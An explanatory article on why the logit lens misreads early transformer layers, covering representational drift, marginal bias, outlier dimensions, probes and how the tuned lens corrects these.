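# Why the logit lens makes early transformer layers look uninformative, and how the tuned lens corrects it

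## What does the logit lens do, and what does it assume?

The logit lens is a technique for getting a next-word prediction from each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output goes to the component that turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction. The logit lens feeds the output of an earlier layer to that same component. Researchers use the resulting predictions to judge at what depth a model arrives at its answer and to divide the stack into stages with different functions.

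The logit lens requires no training, so anyone with a model's weights can apply it. For early layers, it often produces nonsense. This may be because the readout was fitted to last-layer states during training, and it can decode an early state poorly even when that state holds plenty of information. Readers can easily mistake this problem with the readout for a fact about the layers. The tuned lens, a later method, tries to correct the problem by learning a conversion for each layer.

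### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector called the embedding, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and updates at every layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part computes an update, which the model adds to the residual stream.

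Write $h_0$ for the embedding, $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ for the total update that layer $\ell$ adds. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell .$$

In a pre-normalisation transformer, now the usual design, each layer rescales a copy of the state, computes its update from the copy, and adds the update to the original. Only the final normalisation, after the last layer, rescales the state itself. In GPT-2 this is a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

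The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary, then turns the normalised state into one score per token, called a logit. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Work on lenses often uses two measures, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and perplexity. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from a reference distribution $p$ is $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ gives low probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

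### The formula

Because every layer only adds, the last state equals any earlier state plus all the updates that come after it. With $N$ for the final normalisation and $L$ for the number of layers, the model's logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, N\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big).$$

This holds for every $\ell$ and involves no approximation. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, N(h_\ell).$$

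*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens in this way, which shows that its output is a counterfactual prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. Both descriptions fit the formula, but no trained model actually stops at layer 6, and training does not optimize the model to predict well if stopped there.

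The derivation also depends on the pre-normalisation design. In the older post-normalisation design, the model rescales the stream after each addition, so the last state is not a plain sum. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network with post-normalisation, extends the lens to account for the normalisations between an intermediate state and the output, which the lens otherwise skips.

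### The 2020 observation on GPT-2

The name comes from *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's output step to the intermediate states of its 48 layers and found that the results often made sense. They generally went from nonsense in some very early layers to shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register) and then to better guesses, though sometimes one of these phases was missing.

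The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the fragment "an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and then a comma. The comma was the model's final output, but the actual next word was "billion". So the intermediate guesses tended towards the model's final output, whether or not it was right. By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually already ranked high among the 50,257 candidates, even where it was not yet first.

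GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to unembed them, so applying the lens to the raw embedding returns something close to the input token. After the first layer, the input seemed to disappear from the lens's output. The KL divergence from the final distribution dropped steeply at that point, then declined smoothly. This surprised nostalgebraist, since one might expect a gradual change from early layers that resemble the input to late layers that resemble the output.

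An addendum to the post qualifies this. KL divergence is not symmetric, and when nostalgebraist measured it from the input instead of from the output, the jump was much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of that size. Anyone who looked only at the top-ranked token in each layer would have concluded that the model had discarded the input.

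A few months before the logit lens, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied the output layer of BERT, a model that learns to restore missing words, to each of its hidden layers. The output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from all of them, although in training it had only ever received the last one. This is less striking as evidence about prediction, because BERT's output at each position is meant to be the word at that position, whereas GPT-2 has to predict the next token.

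### Why it works at all

nostalgebraist offered two reasons. The first is the residual connection. A layer that computes $x + f(x)$ passes its input through unchanged if $f$ learns to output zero, so keeping the existing directions is the easy default, and a layer will depart from it only if there is something to gain.

The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training. Squared penalties favour many small changes over one large one. Suppose the size of a layer's weights is roughly proportional to the size of the change it makes. One layer that makes a change of size 1 then incurs a penalty of 1, while ten layers that each contribute 0.1 incur a total of $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Weight decay should therefore encourage a model to turn its input into its output a little at a time. The post acknowledges that this explanation fits the smooth part of the curve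 but does not account for the sudden jump after the first layer.

Belrose and colleagues later found some evidence for gradual refinement. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which moving the state would make the prediction worse. At every layer, the update pointed away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak in absolute terms, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in magnitude, but the similarities between random vectors of that dimension would mostly be within about 0.0006 of zero.

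They also deleted layers one at a time. Removing the first layer did serious damage, which is consistent with the jump in GPT-2, but removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. This supports the view that neighbouring layers use similar representations. It is weaker support for the logit lens than it may seem, because the lens at layer 5 of a 32-layer model skips 27 updates at once. Skipping one update can do little harm even when the state is still far from the form that the output layer was trained on.

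### A model that would defeat the lens

The same 2020 post contains a thought experiment that matters more for early layers than its plots do. It considers a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the state it receives in some arbitrary way and then works in the rotated coordinates. Rotations can be undone, so the model loses no information and makes the same predictions as GPT-2, but the logit lens would return meaningless output when applied to it.

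In a toy example without normalisation, states have two entries and the vocabulary is "cat", with unembedding row (1, 0), and "dog", with row (0, 1). The state (3, 0) gives logits of 3 and 0, which is a probability of about 95% for "cat". Rotating the state by 45 degrees turns it into roughly (2.1, 2.1). The lens then gives each word a probability of 50%, as if the model had not yet formed a prediction. Rotating the original state by 90 degrees gives "dog" a probability of about 95%. All three states carry the same information, and someone who knew the angle could recover "cat" from each.

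Work on model compression has made part of this exact. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one rotation $Q$, applied consistently to every weight matrix that touches the residual stream, leaves the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged. The reason is that a rotation preserves length, so that rotating and then normalising gives the same vector as normalising and then rotating. (LayerNorm lacks this symmetry because subtracting the mean singles out one direction, but they show how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm one.)

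This shared rotation does no harm to the lens. It turns every state $h_\ell$ into $Qh_\ell$ and the unembedding into $W_U Q^\top$. With the learned scale absorbed into $W_U$, the lens output is

$$W_U Q^\top N(Q h_\ell) = W_U Q^\top Q\, N(h_\ell) = W_U N(h_\ell),$$

the same as before. The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, and the lens does not care which ones a model happens to have. Trouble comes only when they differ from layer to layer.

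An ordinary transformer cannot freely use a different rotation at each layer. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share one rotation to preserve the computation exactly, because every update is added to the same running sum. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses separate rotations, but has to put extra matrices on the skip connections, the paths that carry the old state forward. The model in the thought experiment therefore needs parts that GPT-2 lacks. An ordinary layer can still use some of its update to cancel information along one direction and write it back along another, though this leaves less of the update for other computation.

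### Not yet computed, or not readable this way

When the lens shows nothing of an answer at layer $\ell$, the model may not have computed the answer yet, or the state may already contain it in a form that the last layer's readout cannot pick up. In the toy model above, the lens gives the same output for a state that does not yet contain an answer and for one that does but lies at 45 degrees.

One of nostalgebraist's examples shows how hard it is to distinguish information that a layer lacks from information that the lens cannot read. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word first only in the very last layers. This output is compatible with two explanations. Attention may fetch the word from its earlier position only at that point, in which case the middle layers at the predicting position do not have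 it. Or the word may arrive much sooner and stay in some other form until the end. A commenter under the post suggested training a linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer's activations, which would not depend on the output layer's coordinates.

Interpretability researchers already apply a rule like this to probes, which are classifiers trained to extract some property from a model's states. Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded based on low probe accuracy" among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may not be expressive enough. Failing to find information with the logit lens is even weaker evidence that the information is absent because the lens, unlike a probe, isn't adjusted to the layer it reads. The 2020 post included a similar caveat, that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

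This restriction is useful for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens instead of the tuned lens because the study is about how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. The logit lens is a valid measure of that closeness, but not of how much the model has worked out so far.

### Three assumptions

The updates that the lens sets to zero are a mixture. Some of the sum is a constant that later layers add whatever the text. Some re-expresses, in new directions, what layer $\ell$ already holds. The rest is new information, from other positions or from further computation. Only the new information is something the lens ought to leave out, since the aim is to see the state before it arrives. Dropping the constant and the re-expression distorts the reading of what is already there. (In a real network the line between re-expressing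 and computing is not sharp, which causes difficulties for any attempt at correction.)

The logit lens is reliable only if later updates average to zero. Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, because the network may have learned to use the average of its later updates as a fixed bias term. In that case, an early state lacks a constant that the output layer was trained to receive, so every early reading is off by the same amount in the same direction.

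The logit lens also requires directions to keep the same meaning across layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it "assumes that representations use the same coordinates in all layers". Residual connections and weight decay give a reason to expect this to hold roughly between neighbouring layers, but much less reason to expect it between layer 3 and layer 48.

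Finally, the lens assumes that the final normalisation suits early states. Ashkboos and colleagues note that each LayerNorm has its own learned scales and offsets, and the last one's were learned only on last-layer states. It also divides each vector by its spread, so a few very large entries in an early state can shrink all the others. This assumption is easy to miss because authors treat the step differently. nostalgebraist's original plots normalised the state but left out the learned scale and offset, and Barez and colleagues write the lens as $W_U h_\ell$, without normalisation.

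## How badly does the logit lens read early layers?

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other model families. In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* about trying the lens on other models. It recovered little of use from the GPT-Neo family, an open replication of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI. Two years later, Belrose and colleagues found and measured similar trouble in BLOOM and OPT, two other open model families. Researchers still rely on these results, though the models are now old. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, cites them when it calls the lens unreliable in early layers.

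### Failures in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

Belrose and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model, as it processed the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The lens showed no interpretable prediction before layer 21, about two thirds of the way through the network.

That is one passage of text, so the exact layer should not carry much weight. On the other hand, the lens had help. Because the plain version did so badly on GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had devised an extended lens that keeps the last transformer layer and skips only the ones in between:

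$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\, N\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is the update the last layer computes when given $h_\ell$ instead of its usual input. If a model does much of its conversion into output form in the last layer, running that layer on an earlier state might convert that state too. According to the 2021 note, a variant decoder "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues call the extension only partially successful, and the blank readings up to layer 21 occur even with it.

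One likely reason is that the last layer learned to work on the states that arrive just before it, and a state from layer 5 may differ as much from those as from the states the unembedding normally receives. The extension also makes the readings harder to interpret, because the last layer's attention and MLP could have just computed information that the state at layer $\ell$ did not contain.

The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the input token the model has just read instead of a plausible next word. In BLOOM 560M, the lens gives the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions, which would be right for BERT but not for a model that predicts the next word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the lens as failing entirely on BLOOM and OPT. This slightly overstates the problem,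 because recovering the input token shows that the state still carries the input. However, the lens may pick up the input at one layer and a prediction at another, and a plot of top tokens does not mark where this changes.

### Does a shared matrix explain the echo?

One obvious possible cause is weight tying, which means using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In a tied model, the embedding $e_v$ of the input token $v$ is also the unembedding row used to compute $v$'s logit. This embedding enters the residual stream at the start, and later layers need not remove it. Ignoring normalisation, it adds its squared length, $e_v \cdot e_v$, to the logit of $v$, but adds only $e_v \cdot e_w$ to the logit of another token $w$. If different tokens have nearly perpendicular embeddings, $e_v \cdot e_w$ is close to zero, which gives the input token a large advantage.

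In untied models, a token's input vector does not already point toward its output vector. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two vectors for each token in two untied models. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. If the lens shows the input token in a model like these, some layer must have added that token's output direction to the hidden state.

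But tying alone does not produce the echo. GPT-2 is tied, yet the input token drops out of its top readings after the first layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is also tied, Belrose and colleagues report a lack of interpretable predictions rather than an echo. The echo can last through half the network only if the updates that follow the embedding also leave its contribution larger than everything else.

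Even the head start is not guaranteed. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured how similar different tokens' embeddings are across dozens of open models and found a group in which the average cosine similarity is far from zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in that group are tied. With a similarity of 0.9, an input embedding of length 1 adds 1 to its own token's logit and 0.9 to that of another token whose embedding has the same length. If the other token's embedding has length 1.2, that token gets 1.08, which is more than the input token gets.

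Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers were harder to read in the tied version of OLMo-1B than in the untied version, even though the tied version uses the same matrix for input and output. They used the tuned lens, so their figures measure the mismatch that remains after a learned correction. At the input, the divergence from the final prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two versions were single training runs on different editions of the training data, so tying may not account for the whole gap. Lopardo and colleagues argue that the output side dominates the shared matrix early in training, which leaves the first layers with embeddings better suited to output than to input.

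Among current models, the echo is mainly a concern for smaller ones. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie the embedding and unembedding matrices, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 do not.

### Marginal bias

Top tokens on one passage give an impression of failure but no measure of it. Belrose and colleagues therefore asked whether the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. Let $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model's final output gives to token $v$ after the text $x_{<t}$, and let $q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. Averaging each over all positions in a large dataset gives $p(v)$ and $q_\ell(v)$, the overall share of probability that each token receives. The marginal bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

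$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. Over the whole dataset, the model gives them average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the lens gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Then

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.3 \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 1.16 + 0.48 - 0.40 = 1.24 \text{ bits}.$$

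In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, again with the last transformer layer included. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is typically 16 times too low, and a bias of 5 bits means it is typically 32 times too low. "Typically" here refers to a geometric mean weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

For comparison, Belrose and colleagues computed the same quantity between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, and got 0.0068 bits. The small model predicts much less well, but it spreads its probability over the vocabulary in almost the same proportions. A model can therefore predict poorly without being biased, so the bias in GPT-Neo's middle layers cannot be explained by the computation being incomplete at that point.

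Marginal bias is also a lower bound on the lens's average error. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average of the individual divergences. If the bias at a layer is 4 bits, the lens is off by at least 4 bits per position on average, regardless of how its predictions vary with the text.

The measured marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits is not enough on its own to show whether the lens favours some vocabulary items over others, as Belrose and colleagues describe, or merely gives a flat output. A lens that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would also count as biased, because it would give common words too little. An even spread over GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits. If the model's average distribution had an entropy of 11 bits (a figure chosen for illustration), the even spread would have a marginal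 bias of 4.6 bits, which is within the measured range.

### Can the layers be a belief that the model updates?

Belrose and colleagues argue that marginal bias rules out interpreting logit lens plots as a model starting with a guess and revising it as evidence comes in. A rational agent cannot know in advance which way the next piece of evidence will move its beliefs. If someone is sure that tomorrow they will think rain less likely, they already have reason to think it less likely today.

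If the lens's output at layer $\ell$ were a rational belief given what the model had computed by that layer, it would equal the expected value of the final belief given the same information. Averaging both sides over the dataset gives $q_\ell(v) = p(v)$ for every token $v$, so the marginal bias would be zero.

In the example above, the lens gives the third token a probability of 0.8 on average and the model's final output gives it 0.2, so anyone can predict a fall of 0.6 without looking at the text. A bettor could make money by selling tickets that pay 1 if the third token comes next, each priced at the lens's probability. The tickets would sell for 0.8 on average and pay out 0.2, a profit of 0.6 each. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits incoherent beliefs this way a Dutch book.

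The bettor's profit depends on the model's average predictions matching how often tokens really occur. A language model's averages could be wrong, but even a very small model seems to get them about right, judging by the Pythia comparison. A lack of information doesn't explain an early layer's bias, because even a layer with no information about the text could avoid all bias by assigning each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

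So the argument holds for the lens's readings but doesn't carry over to the states themselves. Suppose that the state at some layer supports the distribution 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 over three tokens, and that the readout multiplies these probabilities by 1/5, 1/3 and 4, giving 0.1, 0.1, 0.8. Multiplying a probability by a fixed factor is the same as adding a constant to that token's logit, so anyone who knew the constants could subtract them and recover the original distribution. The network could therefore be refining a well-behaved prediction that the readout distorts.

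The logit lens's bias also distorts the changes it shows between layers. If the bias were the same at every layer, it would cancel, and the change in the log-odds between two tokens from one layer to the next would be correct. But the bias has to vary, because at the last layer the lens is the model's own output and its bias is zero by definition. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a bias of 4 to 5 bits has to disappear before the last layer whatever the text, and on a plot this can be mistaken for the model's prediction becoming more definite.

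A reading with large marginal bias is not a rational belief, but the absence of bias does not necessarily make it one. For example, shuffling the model's final predictions among positions would leave their averages unchanged, so the marginal bias would be zero even though the predictions would be useless.

### Newer evidence

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to each layer of a 12-layer model and measured how often each lens's top token was the actual next token, over 204,800 tokens. The table shows some of its results, with layers numbered from 0.

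| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 0, the tuned lens is right three times as often as the logit lens. The gap in percentage points is widest at layer 6, in the middle of the network. Most of the rise in accuracy with depth remains under the tuned lens. At layer 0, the logit lens is 36 points below the model's final accuracy, and the tuned lens recovers 6 of those points. At layer 6, it recovers 8.2 of 28.2. The logit lens makes this model's early layers look worse than they are, but they predict the next word much less accurately than late layers under either lens.

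Descriptions of the lens's output in early layers vary. Barez and colleagues write that early layers tend to produce diffuse predictions, with exceptions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that most of the logit lens's top tokens in early layers come from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The paper attributes this to the lens failing to decode these layers, rather than to models beginning with rare words, and to the group of rarer tokens being the largest, with tens of thousands of members. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token picked at random falls outside the top 1,000 in 98% of cases.

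Some researchers now use the lens only on layers where they trust it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers because early readings can be poorly calibrated. Others still draw conclusions from uninformative readings. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word and tracks that word's probability through 28 layers. The probability stays near zero in layers 0 to 21, and the paper concludes that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. The readings don't support that conclusion. The paper's finding for layers 22 to 27 is better supported. In those layers, the word's probability keeps rising when the model goes on to break the instruction, but peaks and falls when the model obeys. Both groups are read through the same lens at the same layer, so a distortion common to all texts would affect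 them alike and could not easily create the difference, although it could hide a difference in earlier layers.

The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones in explanations, repeated its layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found no sign that this significantly affected the results. The check was exploratory and used one random seed and only some of the layers. The study also scores two fixed answer labels, and a bias towards unrelated tokens distorts those scores less than it distorts a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

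### A probe that finds the answer earlier

If the logit lens misses information, a method that adapts to each layer should find it at an earlier layer. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, using Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and analogy questions, which require matching items by how they relate to other items. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to pick the correct option from the model's state, then compared the probabilities that the classifier and the logit lens gave to the right answer. Both probabilities rose with depth, but the classifier's typically rose at earlier layers.

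*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found a similar gap in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. On simple arithmetic relationships, a linear probe read the final answer with high accuracy by layer 5, but the model's own output stage matched the probe only at layer 8. The paper suggests that the model computes the solution early, then processes it for several more layers before it reaches output form.

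That may be right, but a probe's success is different evidence from a lens reading. The logit lens has no parameters to train, so if it shows the right answer in an early state, the answer must be there in the form that the output layer reads. A probe learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, so it can learn to do part of the task itself. One of the TabPFN tasks was to compute $z = a + b \cdot c$. Suppose that at layer 5 the state holds $a$ along one direction and $b \cdot c$ along another, but the model has not yet added them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's components, so it could do the addition itself and recover $z$ perfectly before the model had computed it.

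Training on labels also teaches the probe to predict the correct answer instead of the model's output. When the model gets a question wrong, the probe may still recover the right answer from the state. Belrose and colleagues give a related reason for training the tuned lens on the model's final predictions: labels can reward a probe for learning more than the model has learned.

The heights of the two curves in the Gemma comparison also aren't directly comparable. The classifier chooses among the options, so it has a fair chance of being right by guessing, while the lens has to pick one token from the whole vocabulary. Which curve rises first is therefore more informative than which is higher. Training the same classifier on shuffled labels would show how much of its success comes from fitting alone.

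The earlier rise in the probe's accuracy is good evidence that Gemma's states contain information about the answer before the logit lens shows it. This could be the answer itself or only information used to compute it, and the probe's accuracy would rise earlier in either case.

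## Why does a shared stream use different directions at different depths?

A direction in the residual stream often changes meaning between the first layer and the last, even though the stream has the same number of entries at every layer and layers only add to it. Belrose and colleagues use the term representational drift for this layer-to-layer change in the directions and statistics with which a model stores the same information. Drift has three components: the average state moves, the variation around it changes shape, and a few coordinates become extremely large at particular layers.

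### Mean, covariance and outlier dimensions

Write $\mu_\ell$ for the average of $h_\ell$ over many texts and positions. The last state is $h_\ell$ plus all later updates, so

$$\mu_L - \mu_\ell = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \mathbb{E}[u_k].$$

If this sum is not zero, the logit lens omits a constant that the output layer depends on. Ignoring normalisation, the logits are missing $W_U(\mu_L - \mu_\ell)$, which is one source of marginal bias.

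The covariance matrix $C_\ell$ describes how states vary around their mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. If a model moves information from one direction to another, the variance usually moves too, which changes the matrix.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of the other coordinates. Just two outlier dimensions among thousands of coordinates can dominate both the mean and the covariance. Belrose and colleagues point out that if the lens's output depends on an outlier dimension that only some layers have, its perplexity may be high at the other layers for that reason alone.

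### A case with two tokens

A two-dimensional example, again without normalisation, shows how a shifted mean and a changed direction combine. Suppose the output layer reads token A along (1, 0) and token B along (0, 1), and an early layer stores A as (3, 1) and B as (4, 0).

| Token stored | State | Logit of A | Logit of B | Lens's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 88% |
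| B | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 98% |

The two states are easy to tell apart because the second entry is 1 for A and 0 for B. But the lens ranks A first for both, and it gives A a higher probability when the state stands for B than when it stands for A. On a plot of top tokens, this layer would seem to predict A regardless of the text.

If the tokens are equally common, the average state is (3.5, 0.5), which favours A by 3 logits. Subtracting the average leaves (−0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.5, −0.5) for B. The lens then predicts B for A's state and A for B's, so correcting only the mean makes both predictions wrong. This happens because the direction that separates the tokens is reversed. Going from B to A changes the early state by (−1, 1), but the output layer favours A when the state changes along (1, −1). Correcting both the mean and the direction requires a constant and a matrix, and the tuned lens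 learns both.

### Covariance in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, using the Frobenius cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(C_\ell, C_m) = \frac{\langle C_\ell, C_m\rangle_F}{\|C_\ell\|_F\,\|C_m\|_F}, \qquad \langle C_\ell, C_m\rangle_F = \sum_{i,j} (C_\ell)_{ij}\,(C_m)_{ij}.$$

Here $\|C\|_F$ is the square root of $\langle C, C\rangle_F$. The formula treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists. Multiplying all of a layer's states by a constant doesn't change the result, so growth in the size of the states does not count as drift.

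Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance, which can hide how similar the layers are in their other dimensions. For example, if one layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and a second layer is identical except that one coordinate has a variance of 10,000, their similarity is only about 0.10. Two layers that share the outlier have a similarity of almost exactly 1, even if their other 99 coordinates have nothing in common.

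After removing the two outlier dimensions, Belrose and colleagues found that covariances change smoothly across layers, so that layers further apart have less similar covariances. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the last layer, which is bad for the logit lens because its readout is fitted to that layer.

Covariance is an indirect measure of drift, though, and can understate or overstate it. It is the same for a direction and its reverse, so it can miss a reversal. In the two-token example, suppose the last layer stores A as (3, 0) and B as (0, 3). The early and late covariance matrices then differ only by a constant factor, so their similarity is exactly 1, but the lens still fails. Similarity can also fall when a layer adds new information along an unused direction and leaves everything else in place. If the variances go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), for example, the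 similarity is only 0.71.

### Applying one layer's conversion to another layer

A more direct test of whether two layers store information alike is to decode one with a conversion made for the other. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a translator, a matrix and a bias vector that convert the layer's states into a form the output layer can read. They define the transfer penalty as the increase in loss when a translator $T_\ell$, trained at layer $\ell$, receives states from another layer $m$:

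$$\text{penalty}(\ell \to m) = \text{loss}(T_\ell, h_m) - \text{loss}(T_\ell, h_\ell).$$

The loss is cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were generally low, especially between nearby layers, so these layers store the information that matters for the prediction in similar ways.

Across pairs of layers, the penalty had a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity. This statistic compares rankings, and −1 would mean that pairs with more similar covariances always had lower penalties. The correlation supports using covariance as a rough guide. But both quantities depend on the distance between layers, which alone would produce some correlation, so the figure does not establish that changes in covariance cause the translators to fail.

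Unlike covariance similarity, the penalties are also asymmetric. They are higher for translators trained on layers with the outlier dimensions and tested on layers without them than for the reverse. (Belrose and colleagues count the layers with outliers from layer 5 here, not from layer 4.) They don't give a cause, but a mechanism they describe elsewhere in the paper would fit. A probe can use a direction with a large, nearly constant value as a hidden bias term, even if that value carries no information about the text. A translator trained at layer 20 could rely on the outliers in this way and would lose its bias term at layer 2, while one trained at layer 2 could not have learned to rely on them because they are absent there.

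The asymmetry could also come from how the penalty is defined. Suppose the loss is 5 at layer 2 but 3 at layer 20, whichever translator is used, because the later states hold more information. The penalty from layer 20 to layer 2 is then 5 − 3 = 2, and the penalty in the other direction is 3 − 5 = −2. The layers without the outliers are also the earliest ones, so some asymmetry would appear even in a model with no outliers.

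### Where outlier dimensions come from

Much of the recent work on outliers concerns massive activations, extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the largest coordinates through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks add the extreme values, which stay in the stream for most of its depth. Near the end, one or more layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The paper's counts treat attention and feed-forward parts separately, and the table converts them into layers.

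| Model | Layers | Outliers added at | Outliers cancelled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The extreme values persist because the stream is a running sum, and intermediate layers typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, too little to cancel the extreme values. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this account with evidence from networks without residual connections, where massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely stop spreading to later ones.

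Sun and colleagues also explain how a single layer can produce such large values. In Llama 2 7B, the amount that the feed-forward network adds to outlier coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised state, $s$ is a direction that the outlier coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Since the projection onto $s$ is squared, doubling it quadruples the output, while a state at right angles to $s$ gets nothing. The shared direction also explains why the affected coordinates spike together.

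The first token of a text is especially prone to this. Because it can attend only to itself, early attention applies the same linear map to it whatever follows, and that map turns it towards $s$. In all seven models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them later in the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the outliers of Qwen3-4B to layer 7. It reports that the normalisation before the feed-forward network also contributes, by amplifying the first token more than the others.

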